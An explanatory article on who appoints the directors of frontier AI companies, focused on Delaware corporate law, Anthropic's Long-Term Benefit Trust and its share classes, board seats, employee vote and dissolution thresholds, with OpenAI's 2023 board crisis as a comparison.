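# Who should appoint the directors of frontier AI companies: trustees, founders, investors or regulators

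## What the power to appoint directors controls

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, build the most capable AI systems. Each has a board of directors that can dismiss the chief executive and stop a product. The appointer is the person or body with the legal power to elect the directors and, usually, to remove them. The appointer therefore has the final say inside the company.

Trustees hold votes for a stated purpose, not for their own gain. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that one body of trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and that a nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of OpenAI's commercial company. Founders usually keep the power to appoint directors by holding shares with extra votes. Investors get it by buying voting shares or by making a board seat a condition of investing.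 Governments can take it by statute or through a golden share, which carries special vetoes or appointment rights and little or no economic value.

Each possible appointer can be judged by two tests. The first is whether its directors can stop a dangerous model. If a company finds that a system it has just trained could help someone cause mass deaths, the directors need the votes and the information to halt, delay or restrict it in time. The second is whether the arrangement holds up under commercial pressure, because halting a model costs money and the people who stand to lose that money will push back.

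OpenAI's board did badly on the second test in 2023. It had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so on November 17. Employees revolted and investors pressured the board. Four days later, Altman was back and most of the directors behind the dismissal were leaving. An independent review found that the dismissal was prompted by a breakdown in trust rather than concern about AI safety, so the episode is poor evidence on the first test.

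Both tests start from company law, mostly Delaware's, because Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are Delaware corporations. Delaware amended its corporation statute in the summer of 2026, but Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026) lists changes to only three sections, none of them about how directors are chosen or what duties they owe and to whom.

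### What a board does and leaves to others

Section 141 of the Delaware General Corporation Law places a corporation's business under the direction of its board, unless the company's charter (its founding document, formally the certificate of incorporation) provides otherwise. Most directors have other jobs and leave the daily running of the company to its officers, the chief executive and other senior executives. The directors choose the chief executive and make the largest decisions themselves, such as whether to merge or issue new shares. Some of those decisions also go to a shareholder vote.

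A board does not ordinarily pick training runs or read every safety test, and it may not even decide on releases. At OpenAI, according to Stokel-Walker, the chief executive or a designated substitute decides whether a model is safe enough to release. A board that disagrees has to step in, which it can do only if it knows about the decision. Delaware law helps a little by letting every director examine the company's records for a purpose reasonably related to the job. A company that refuses has to prove to the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, that the purpose is improper. This right is strong for a director who already suspects something, but much less useful to one who doesn't.

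Boards also delegate work to committees, which may have only one member. A committee can use the board's full powers on the subject assigned to it, but it cannot change the bylaws or approve a step that legally requires a shareholder vote. Whoever appoints directors therefore has reason to care who sits on the safety committee as well as the board.

### The parts of the appointment power

Control of a board consists of several powers, and an appointer can hold some of them without the others.

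Shareholders elect directors at an annual meeting. Under the default rules in the Delaware Code, each share carries one vote and the candidates with the most votes win, so a holder of 51% of the votes can fill every seat. A charter can instead provide for cumulative voting, which gives each share as many votes as there are seats and lets a shareholder cast them all for one candidate. In a company with 800 shares and seven seats, a holder of 101 shares can cast 707 votes for one person. The other 699 shares carry 4,893 votes, enough to give seven rivals 699 each, so just over an eighth of the shares is enough to win a seat.

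The right to remove directors is separate from the right to appoint them. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can ordinarily remove any director, or the whole board, with or without cause. "Cause" means serious misconduct or something close to it. There are two main exceptions. Cumulative voting protects directors whom a minority could have elected. And if a company staggers its board, dividing the directors into groups whose terms end in different years, shareholders can remove a director only for cause unless the charter also allows removal without cause.

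Delaware's judges have protected this right. Jones Day's *Delaware Court of Chancery Invalidates For-Cause Removal Requirement for Unclassified Boards* (2016) describes a dispute at VAALCO, whose board announced that any attempt to remove directors without cause would be void. The court struck down the provisions the board relied on because VAALCO had neither a staggered board nor cumulative voting. In *Kurtz v. Holbrook* (2010), summarized in Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation*, the court reaffirmed that directors cannot remove one another and invalidated a proposed bylaw that would have shrunk the board.

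The right to elect directors is much weaker without the right to remove them. Directors stay in office until shareholders elect a successor, and on a board with three staggered groups a full term lasts three years. Suppose a director chosen in May votes in September to release a model that the appointer thinks is dangerous. An appointer with the right to remove directors can act that week, but without it has to wait for the next election, when the model has been out for months. A director who knows the appointer can't remove them also has less reason to listen.

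There is something to be said on the other side. A director whom nobody can remove at will is safer from an appointer who has come under pressure too. For stopping a model quickly, though, removal is the part that counts, and Delaware's default is to keep it with election: where one class of shares elects a director, only that class votes on removing the director without cause. (On the wording of the statute this covers removal *without* cause, so a majority of all the voting shares can presumably still remove such a director for cause.)

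When a director is removed, the directors still in office choose the replacement unless the charter or bylaws provide otherwise. An appointer could therefore remove a director without being able to choose the next one. Section 223 guards against this where a class of shares has its own seats, by leaving the choice to the remaining directors whom that class elected.

An appointer's control also depends on the number of seats on the board. Four seats are a majority on a board of seven but not on a board of nine. If the bylaws set the size of the board and the directors can amend the bylaws, a hostile group of directors could add two seats and, by default, fill them. An appointer can protect itself by having the charter fix the number of seats, since changing it then takes a charter amendment, or by having the right to appoint a majority of the board whatever its size. Anthropic uses the second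 approach. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, describes the Trust's directors as a majority of the authorized board.

A motion needs a majority of the directors present, so a tied motion fails and the company continues what it was already doing, even if the motion was to stop a dangerous model. A charter can prevent ties by giving one director extra votes, so the side with more directors does not always control the board. If a deadlock threatens the business with irreparable injury and the shareholders cannot end it, the Court of Chancery can appoint a custodian, whose task is normally to keep the business going.

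### A board of seven

On a seven-seat board where each director has one vote and everyone is present, four directors chosen by the same appointer can outvote the other three. They can dismiss the chief executive, hire another, and tell the new one to hold back a model's release.

With three of the seven seats, the appointer loses four to three if the other directors all vote against it. Its directors can object, have their objections minuted and read the company's records. They can also force a meeting by withholding consent, because a board can act without one only if every director consents. They cannot pass a resolution unless one of the other four directors joins them or at least two of the four are absent. Four directors are a quorum on a board of seven, the minimum for a valid meeting, and three votes are a majority of those four.

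If one of the appointer's four seats falls vacant, a vote to remove the chief executive can tie three to three. The motion then fails and the chief executive stays. The appointer has lost its majority, although nobody has taken away any of its rights, and it can regain that majority by filling the seat.

Anthropic was in this position shortly before its listing. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, counted three directors from the Trust, two from the common shareholders and one from the investors who held preferred shares. The seventh seat, the Trust's fourth, was empty from Jay Kreps's resignation in May 2026 until at least early October. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties except in votes that involved a conflict of interest for him. Amodei would therefore have decided a three-three split over whether to release a model. If the board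 had split three-three over whether to dismiss him, the conflict would presumably have taken away his casting vote, but the motion would have failed regardless.

The four directors may disagree with the appointer or with each other, so they won't necessarily cast four votes for the appointer, as the arithmetic above assumes. What the appointer can do about this again depends on its power to remove them. If a single holder owns the whole class of shares that elects those four, it can replace two of them by signing a written consent, without a shareholder meeting, unless the charter forbids that.

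### Votes without money, and money without votes

A trust that has invested no money in a company can elect directors because its shares need not carry the same voting rights as other shares. Under section 151 of the Delaware Code, a corporation may issue several classes of stock with full, limited or no voting power, as long as the charter sets out the terms.

Companies commonly use share classes to multiply some shareholders' votes. According to Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 151*, Facebook and Google gave their founders shares with ten votes each and sold the public shares with one vote or none. Suppose founders own a fraction *x* of a company in ten-vote shares and everyone else has one-vote shares. The founders have a majority of the votes, and can elect the whole board, when 10*x* is greater than 1 − *x*, so they need just over one-eleventh of the shares, or about 9.1%.

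A charter can also reserve particular board seats for a class of stock, however small its economic stake. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic does both, and that it has five classes of common stock but offered only one for sale.

### What directors owe, and to whom

Directors are fiduciaries, people who hold power for someone else's benefit, and they owe their duties to the corporation and its shareholders regardless of who appointed them. At a conventional Delaware corporation, they may consider employees, customers or the wider world only where doing so also serves the shareholders' financial interests, according to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don’t Apply to PBC in Change of Control* (2026). When they sell control of the company, a rule from the *Revlon* case requires them to seek the best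 price reasonably available. A director of such a company who wants to shelve a profitable model can still argue, often correctly, that a catastrophe would hurt the share price, but that is an awkward basis for a safety decision.

The public benefit corporation removes much of the awkwardness. It is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit, and under section 365 of the Delaware Code its directors must balance that benefit against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of the people the company affects. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's commercial company. The form is no longer unusual. Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* counts nearly two dozen that trade on public markets or plan to.

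In practice, the "must balance" duty is closer to a permission than a command. A director satisfies it with any informed and disinterested decision, unless it is one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." Directors who hold back a model for safety would normally meet that standard, and directors who release the same model after a careful discussion would very often meet it too. The statute also rules out any duty to the public as such, and only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over the balancing. The company has to report on its public benefit at least every two years, but the report goes to shareholders. Members of the public have no vote on anything, including who the directors are.

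A July 2026 ruling is the first written decision on what this means when control of such a company changes hands. MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students, was running out of cash. Two of its lenders, which already held 25.5% of its common stock, offered to lend more in exchange for an option to convert debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 in the last funding round. Converting the debt could raise their stake to about 85%. They would also get the right to name seven directors, a majority of the board, and a veto over hiring and firing managers. A committee of independent directors approved the deal, and other shareholders sued, mainly arguing that the committee had not looked hard enough for a better offer.

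The court dismissed the case. According to Cooley, it held that *Revlon* does not bind directors who have to balance three sets of interests, and that the shareholders had attacked only the financial side of the committee's work. The judge left open whether a stricter review might apply to a later sale.

This case helps a board that wants to turn down a high offer from a reckless buyer. But the law also protected the directors of MPower, a mission-driven company that was short of money, when they signed away the power to appoint a majority of its board. The students MPower exists to serve had no vote on who would fill those seats.

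Anthropic's lawyers had seen that public benefit corporation status would not be enough by itself. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman describe adopting that status as the company's first step, and adding a body of trustees with the power to elect directors as the main innovation.

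## How a trust elects most of Anthropic's board

The Long-Term Benefit Trust owns one share of Anthropic, the company's only Class T share. The share carries no claim on profits, but its holder can elect and remove four of the seven directors. The Trust held 1,000 such shares until a charter amendment in September 2026 combined them into one, as loops reports. The Trust's power stayed the same because it already held all of them.

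The Trust has places for five voting trustees, who decide how to use the share. The directors they elect, called Class T directors, have the same duties as the rest of the board, which supervises the chief executive. A trustee worried about a model therefore has to work through directors, who usually work through the chief executive.

According to Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus, the share has no vote on matters that go to shareholders generally, so the trustees have no say over the other three directors. The share now has no economic rights either, but in 2023 Morley and colleagues, who helped design the Trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, described its financial claim as "very small". Trustees are supposed to gain nothing when the company does well, so that they have no financial reason to avoid appointing directors who might cost it money.

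### A purpose instead of beneficiaries

In an ordinary trust, a trustee looks after property for particular people. If a grandmother leaves money in trust for two grandchildren and the trustee squanders it, the grandchildren can sue. Anthropic wanted its Trust to serve humanity in general, but humanity as a whole can't sue. Delaware law allows for this with the purpose trust, which serves a stated purpose and has no beneficiaries. Someone must still be able to enforce that purpose, and Delaware's statute lets the trust agreement specify who.

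Anthropic's agreement gives the right to sue the trustees to the company and to groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Morley and colleagues present enforcement as a form of accountability, which is fair, since somebody should be able to act against a trustee who abuses the position. But the threat of a lawsuit mostly pushes trustees to protect investors' financial interests, which is odd for a body that exists partly to check the company and its shareholders. If the trustees chose directors who shelved a lucrative model, angry investors could sue and argue that the trustees had neglected the financial side of their job. If the directors approved everything instead, the public could not sue, and the company and its investors would have little reason to.

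The Trust has the same purpose as the company, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The company's first charter, from 2021, instead promised the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" (Willison, 2026). The current purpose also requires the trustees to ensure that Anthropic balances its mission against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of the people it affects. A trustee who wanted to wind the company down as too dangerous would therefore have to explain how that decision accounted for shareholders' interests.

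Besides its five voting trustees, the Trust has an administrative trustee, a Delaware trust institution. This trustee has a few narrow powers, and its job is to keep the Trust under Delaware's laws and courts.

### Why public benefit status was not enough

When Anthropic published the design in 2023, it argued that directors are accountable only to shareholders, who alone can elect, remove and sue them. Companies also often pay directors in shares. The directors of a public benefit corporation may weigh the public's interests against profit, but nobody who represents the public can do anything if they don't.

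Anthropic's second argument concerned externalities, which are a deal's good or bad effects on people who took no part in it. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company for better terms, but people who breathe a factory's smoke usually can't. Anthropic argued that ordinary corporate governance serves such outsiders worse as these effects grow, and that AI might have enormous ones before laws catch up, including threats to national security and to humanity. It therefore created a new kind of shareholder that has votes but no money at stake.

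The Trust addresses only part of the problem Anthropic described. Ordinary shareholders can still sue a Class T director, and the Class T share gives the trustees no vote on directors' pay. The Trust probably could not sue over a failure to balance the three interests, because the law reserves that right for shareholders with larger holdings and the Trust has a single share with no economic value. Still, the power to elect and remove directors is the most valuable part, because any director can lose a seat, while few need to fear a lawsuit over Delaware's undemanding balancing duty.

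Anthropic had extreme events in mind for the Trust and did not expect the trustees to interfere in ordinary business. It said the Trust could give the company's leaders reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks, or to protect them against theft by a state, instead of racing to be first to market. Anthropic also called the Trust an experiment, with a design it was not yet ready to recommend to others.

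### From one seat in five to four in seven

Anthropic has planned this almost since its founding. Its first large funding round, in 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect a first director in 2023. The company redesigned the plan in the meantime, and in 2023 it amended its charter to create the Class T shares.

Morley and colleagues describe a five-member board on which the trustees would elect one director at first, then two, and finally three. Each step depended on time or on how much money the company had raised, and Anthropic said the Trust would elect a majority within four years. The charter set the last step for May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first.

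Anthropic gave two reasons for going slowly. It wanted room to correct an untested design, and it thought a young company works best with few people involved in its decisions, while a mature one affects the world more and needs more checks. Those reasons make sense for most companies, but less so for one whose founders expected AI to become immensely powerful soon, because the company might make the decisions the check was meant for before the check was in place.

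The Trust was slow to use its power. It filled its first seat in 2024 with Jay Kreps, a software executive, and its second in 2025 with Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. By November 2024 Anthropic had raised about $13.7 billion, more than twice the amount in the charter. The trustees had elected two of the five directors by the summer of 2025, though they could have elected a majority by then if the board made the required determination promptly.

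The Trust's third director came in February 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced that Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and deputy White House chief of staff, had joined the board. The board had grown to seven seats by then, and according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*, the Trust gained the right to elect four of them that same month. On April 14, 2026, Anthropic announced that the Trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. His appointment gave the Trust's directors their first majority, four of seven seats, more than two and a half years after Anthropic had made the Trust's design public.

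Some of the delay was planned, and good candidates who are independent of the company take time to find. But Anthropic released several generations of Claude models while the Trust's directors were in the minority. Their majority then lasted less than seven weeks, because Kreps resigned in May. loops presumes that he left over a conflict of interest.

### Who sits on the board

The table lists the directors shown by loops on October 7, 2026, and which voters fill each seat now that the company is public, according to Zinner.

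| Director | Elected by | Who fills the seat after the listing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive | Common shareholders | General shareholder vote |
| Daniela Amodei, president and chairperson | Common shareholders | General shareholder vote |
| Yasmin Razavi | Holders of voting preferred shares | General shareholder vote |
| Reed Hastings | The Trust | The Trust |
| Chris Liddell | The Trust (inferred) | The Trust |
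| Vas Narasimhan | The Trust | The Trust |
| Vacant since Jay Kreps resigned | The Trust | The Trust |

Anthropic did not say who appointed Liddell when it announced his appointment. His entry is an inference that loops made by elimination, since other shareholders had filled the remaining seats.

The vacant seat leaves the Trust without its majority of the directors in office, and it had apparently still not been filled in late October. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story about the prospectus, described the board roles of Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan but mentioned no fourth Trust director.

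Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, after the company priced an offering of 980 million Class A shares (Anthropic, 2026). Holders of those shares cannot vote on the Trust's four board seats. They can vote on the other three, but the founders' Class F share has a majority of that vote by itself. The listing seems to have ended the separate investor seat, which Anthropic created in 2023, together with the Class T shares, to keep investors represented on the board. A general vote now fills that seat.

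Zinner, working from the final prospectus of November 2026, reports that one of the Trust's four seats needs an additional approval, a condition that the usual summary of "four of seven" omits. If the trustees cannot get it, they can fill only three seats by themselves, the same number the vacancy left them with. The cover of the October prospectus says the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove its directors, which suggested some kind of limit.

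Anthropic designed the Trust to be independent of management, but the Trust's power over the board has made it easier for a manager to sit on one of the board's committees. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, treats a company as "controlled" when one holder dominates the election of its directors, and excuses it from some rules on independence. According to KSL, the Trust's power puts Anthropic in this category. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominations and governance committee, which would otherwise have to be independent of management.

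In October, however, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell, both Trust directors. If the board has given the committee real powers, they can use them without the founders' votes. The committee could also get the board's attention early, which is much of the difficulty in stopping a release.

Neither man is an AI specialist, and neither is Hastings. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that the Trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. The trustees' backgrounds support this. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists them as Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organization and chairs the Trust; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Stubbs. The fifth place was vacant. In 2023 the trustees included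 Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI safety.

Technical knowledge may matter less than Mowshowitz's remark implies. Narasimhan has overseen the approval of more than 35 new medicines, and drug companies regularly give up on expensive products that fail safety trials. Someone used to that may find it easier to hold back a model than an AI researcher would after spending years trying to build it. But a director without technical training depends more on what the company's staff choose to explain, so the information that reaches the board and the trustees matters more.

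### What the trustees can find out

The trustees have a right to advance notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company or its business. loops gives two examples from the charter: the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. If Anthropic planned to hand such a model to another company, the trustees would know beforehand and could press the directors they elected to vote against it.

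The Trust's right to notice is weaker than a veto. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, says the Trust can block important decisions. The accounts by Anthropic and its lawyers mention notice and the election of directors, so the Trust presumably blocks most decisions through the directors' votes. If so, it can do this only when enough of the directors chosen by the trustees are in office and agree with them. The clearest veto that loops found in the charter protects the Trust itself, since nobody can convert its Class T share into ordinary stock without its consent.

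Morley and colleagues describe an agreement that also lets the trustees request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. The company can refuse, for example, to protect confidential customer information or when the expense or effort would clearly be unreasonable and far exceed the benefit. These exceptions look modest. Trustees should easily be able to get the results of a dangerous-capability test, but they might be refused customers' conversations with Claude. Like directors using their right to inspect records, though, trustees first have to know what to ask for.

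By mid-2026 Anthropic was giving the trustees regular safety briefings. They could also request an outside review of a risk report, in which the company assesses how dangerous its systems are, and approve the choice of reviewers. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling catastrophic risks from its models, provides for these reports. The four trustees have other careers and cannot check a technical assessment themselves, so an outside review gives them a second opinion. Their power to approve the reviewers matters because a company that picked its own could pick lenient ones. An outside review does not by itself delay a release.

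When Bernanke joined, Anthropic said that the trustees also advise the board and the company's leaders on critical decisions, especially about AI's risks and its effects on society, and that he would contribute to the company's economic research. The trustees also have some access to the public, since Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary from the Trust. Anthropic says it will publish the report every year, which is more than Delaware law requires. A critical commentary could embarrass the company, but trustees may be reluctant to criticize the company in its own report.

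Outsiders could not check much of this until late October 2026, because the trust agreement was secret. On October 7 loops complained that neither it nor a separate voting agreement was public, and noted that the voting agreement might require the Trust to appoint directors in certain ways. The Wall Street Journal report still called the Trust opaque on October 22. On October 26 Anthropic filed its prospectus with 33 exhibits. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the trust agreement as exhibit 99.1. It also lists a stockholders' agreement but nothing called a voting agreement, possibly because private companies' voting agreements commonly end when the company goes public.

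### What the trustees cannot do

The trustees do not run Anthropic. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the company's prospectus explicitly denies them authority over day-to-day management and setting strategy. They don't approve individual models, prices or the rules for what Claude will refuse to do. They also can't give orders to the directors they elect, because a Class T director, like any other, has to reach an independent judgment.

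It is less clear who makes the final decision on a dangerous release. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement that such a decision go to the board. If management can release a model without asking the directors, the majority elected by the Trust can help only if those directors learn of the plan in time and call a vote.

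That leaves removing directors as the trustees' strongest response to a board that ignores them, and the listing has made this more awkward. American listed companies generally have to report a director's departure within four business days. If the trustees dismissed two directors over a planned release, investors would know about the dispute within a week, and the trustees would have to stand by their decision while the share price reacted.

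## What can overrule or dissolve the trust

Bad publicity can stop the trustees from removing a director, and so can Anthropic's rules. For one of the trustees' four seats, the board's nominating committee can refuse what they want and put the question to Anthropic's employees. A large enough majority of shareholders can also end the Trust, and the trustees can end it themselves if the board agrees.

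### The employee vote on one seat

The special rule covers a single "designated" director. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese account of a TechCrunch story, the trustees need the nominating committee's approval to choose this director, or to remove the director without alleging misconduct. If the committee withholds approval, the employees decide. This matches Zinner's finding that one seat needs an additional approval.

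Employees vote on this through Class E shares. Anthropic's October prospectus says these shares go to employees other than the co-founders, have no economic rights and carry votes on only a few matters. Popular AI describes those matters as "specified protections", which suggests the employees' role goes beyond this seat. Leaving out the founders makes sense, because a dispute that reached an employee vote would probably be between them and the trustees. But one founder, Daniela Amodei, sits on the committee that first decides whether to refuse the trustees.

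The seat matters so much because the founders' Class F share lets them fill three of the seven seats, and the designated director would give them a fourth vote. Suppose the founders' three directors want to release a model and the Trust's other three directors want to hold it back. If the designated director sides with the founders, the release goes ahead by four votes to three.

The trustees could respond by trying to remove the designated director. If the committee refuses and the employees back the director, the director stays and the board keeps its majority for release. The trustees could still replace their other three directors immediately, but that wouldn't help because those three already agree with them. A ballot of the whole staff also takes time, and the company may release the model before the votes are counted.

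Waiting for the next election might not help either, because the director would stay on until the trustees elected a successor, who would need the committee's approval too. A designated director backed by the committee and the staff could therefore apparently stay for years against the trustees' wishes. The trustees can presumably still remove the director for misconduct, but voting to release a model that the trustees consider dangerous is unlikely to count as misconduct.

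An empty seat helps the founders less, but it still helps them, because a three-three tie defeats a motion to halt a release. Neither 凤凰网 nor Zinner mentions any right for the committee or the employees to pick a director themselves, so if they turn down the trustees' candidate, the seat presumably stays vacant. This could come up soon, since the trustees had a vacancy to fill when the prospectus came out, although it may not be the designated seat.

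Mowshowitz concludes that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. That is right about the board majority, but the nominating committee first has to refuse, the staff have to agree, and the designated director has to vote with the founders. The trustees may be able to prevent the committee's refusal. Boards ordinarily choose their committees' members, so four loyal Trust directors could presumably change the nominating committee before a dispute started. The Trust directors would no longer have the votes once the designated director had changed sides.

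It is hard to guess how the employees would vote. They know the models better than the trustees do, and many of them joined a company that advertised its caution. At least one has written publicly that abolishing the Trust without a good replacement would be a reason to quit. But many also own stock that could lose much of its value in a long halt, and they work for the executives the trustees might be trying to restrain.

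In 2023 OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive against the board. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic seems to have written this kind of employee power into its rules. The advantages are that the trustees know in advance which decision the staff can reverse, and that the staff have no formal say over the other three seats, though they could still threaten to leave.

### The dispute over a "powerless" Trust

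Shareholders' power over the Trust is older than the employee vote. In 2023 Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described "failsafe" provisions that let large enough supermajorities of shareholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajorities would rise as the Trust gained seats, but Anthropic did not give the percentages.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the website AI Lab Watch, argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024) that this omission mattered a great deal. If a few large investors could reach the threshold, the trustees could do only what those investors would tolerate. The investors might never need to hold a vote, because trustees who knew they could lose their powers would avoid appointing directors likely to provoke one. Stein-Perlman also took the secrecy as evidence of weak protections, since a company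 with strong ones would want people to see them. He allowed that some group might need to step in if the Trust collapsed or did something illegitimate.

After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. TIME reports that he told them it couldn't. He also said that Amazon and Google held no voting shares, so their stakes wouldn't count towards a supermajority to rewrite the Trust's rules. This left open who did hold the voting shares.

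After reading Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, Stein-Perlman provisionally judged its voting threshold reasonable. His remaining doubts were mostly about how many voting shares each investor owned. He still wanted Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, or at least let an outsider read it and report any serious problems.

Morley and colleagues described a clause that lets the company and some shareholders sue the trustees, and Stein-Perlman worried that this was a second way to overrule them. Someone independent of Anthropic then told him that the clause was normal under Delaware law and applied only when trustees broke the rules, but he had not confirmed this himself.

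If that is right, the power to enforce the trust is much narrower than a power to override it. Shareholders would lose in court if they merely disliked a director the trustees had chosen. They would have to show a breach, such as a trustee taking a bribe or ignoring the duty to balance the company's mission against other interests. The company can also sue, but its board ordinarily controls its lawsuits and the Trust elects most of the board, so shareholders are more likely to be the ones who sue if the trustees commit a breach.

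By October 2026 the certificate gave shareholders no way to override the Trust. loops found that even converting the Trust's share with its consent took supermajorities of several share classes. Any power to dissolve the Trust without its consent therefore had to be in the trust agreement. Later that month, once the agreement was public, 凤凰网 reported the threshold for dissolving it as 85% of ordinary shareholders.

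### Who could block an 85% vote

Shareholders with just over 15% of the votes can defeat a proposal that needs 85%. Whether any one group has that much depends on which shares count.

Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, as Zinner reports, and both hold Class N shares, which have no ordinary votes. Dina (2026), in *‘Pledged to donate 80% of our wealth’*, estimates that the seven founders own about 2% each, or 14% together. Without Amazon's and Google's stakes, Class A shares make up at most 72% of the company, so the founders' 14% would be about 19% of the Class A vote. The table shows how these stakes would count under three possible rules.

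| Shares that count | Founders | Amazon | Google | Who could block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Class A only | About 19% | None | None | The founders alone |
| Classes A and N | About 14% | 14.6% | 13.4% | Any two of the three |
| Classes A and F | About 60% | None | None | The founders alone |

The first rule is the most likely. Class N shares vote only where the law requires it, and Israel's answer in 2024 also left out non-voting stock. 凤凰网 mentions the 85% vote when describing what happens once the founders' special share is gone, which counts against the third rule.

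Under the first rule, though, the founders' block is less secure than the table suggests. The figure of "about 2%" for each founder is rounded and dates from September, before Anthropic issued new shares in its listing. If each founder now owned 1.5%, together they would have 14.6% of the Class A vote and would need another shareholder to join them. Amazon and Google could also weaken the block by selling, because Class N shares generally turn into voting Class A shares when an unrelated buyer acquires them. If both sold all their shares, founders with a combined 14% of the company would have only about 14% of the vote.

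The investors who bought shares in the listing could not block a vote by themselves. Anthropic (2026) sold them 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, or about $94 billion of stock. At the expected valuation of $1.5 trillion that KSL reported, this is about 6% of the company and 9% of the Class A vote. They might matter more by not voting than by opposing the change, because the rule may require 85% of all Class A shares, not just of the votes cast. In that case, not voting has the same effect as voting to keep the Trust.

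This makes a hostile takeover of the Trust very expensive. A buyer who wanted to dissolve the Trust, install managers who care only about profit and resell the shares at a higher price would need 85% of the Class A shares. At the same valuation, those shares would cost more than $900 billion, and many holders would have to be willing to sell. Such a takeover was a reasonable fear in 2024, when nobody outside knew the threshold, but the 85% requirement makes it very unlikely.

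Investors also have little reason to dissolve the Trust while the founders' share exists. The four seats would presumably pass to the general shareholder vote, where the founders have a majority, so dissolving the Trust would give the founders the whole board. Investors might accept that if they thought the founders cared more about profit than the trustees did, but they would gain no control themselves.

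Once the founders lose their special share, however, dissolving the Trust would give ordinary shareholders the power to elect every director. The founders' ordinary shares might no longer be enough to prevent this, because the founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If they gave away 80% of their stock, their combined stake would fall from 14% of the company to less than 3%, and blocking the dissolution would depend on whoever held the rest. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. Shareholders would then have the most to gain from dissolving it.

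Anthropic has planned for some of this. According to KSL, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms once the founders' special share is gone. On a seven-seat board, shareholders who had dissolved the Trust would normally need two annual elections to win a majority. The company's rules would also still bind directors to its public benefit purpose if the Trust's share disappeared or passed to someone indifferent to that purpose. Such a duty leaves directors a lot of discretion, though, as MPower's sale showed.

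### The trustees' own exit

The Trust can also dissolve itself if the board approves. According to KSL, the filing says that Anthropic wanted to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". A government might, for example, take over the job of checking AI companies, or the trustees might decide that the Trust's design had failed.

This may be the easiest way to end the Trust, because it might need only seven people rather than the holders of most of a trillion dollars' worth of stock. The trustees appoint new trustees by majority vote. If they also decide on an exit that way, three of the five trustees could approve it and four of the seven directors could accept it. Those four could be the three directors elected by the founders and one designated director who sided with them.

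Those three trustees would have to agree to it, willingly or under pressure. They have no shares to protect, so they should be harder to persuade than investors. But a company in a financial crisis could tell them that the Trust was deterring lenders and that the mission would be worse off if Anthropic collapsed. Some trustees might sincerely agree. The board's approval would then be a poor safeguard, since the directors would be hearing the same argument.

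### Whether anyone should overrule the trustees

There is a good case for some kind of override, because the trustees choose their own successors and decide who fills most of the board of an extremely powerful company. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that relying on them is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." A foreign government could blackmail a trustee, or a majority could fall under the influence of a rival company. Honest trustees can also make terrible decisions. A lawsuit might eventually deal with corruption, but a court is unlikely to remove trustees for bad judgment, and it might act too slowly in either case.

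OpenAI's history is evidence for both sides. Fortune (2026) reports on a paper whose author argues that the directors who dismissed Altman hurt investors and the mission they were supposed to protect. Altman is still at OpenAI, while the safety-minded directors and several leading researchers have left, so the attempt to improve safety probably harmed it. On this view, even well-meaning guardians may do harm when they can act without much restraint. But the directors lost their seats because employees and investors forced them to back down, which can also support an argument for protecting guardians better, at least from people who stand to lose money.

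The 85% rule is a fairly good check on trustees. Nearly all of the shareholders might unite against trustees who had plainly gone rogue, but probably not against trustees who had merely cost them money. The rule is slow, though, so it would be little use if captured trustees meant to do something dangerous within days.

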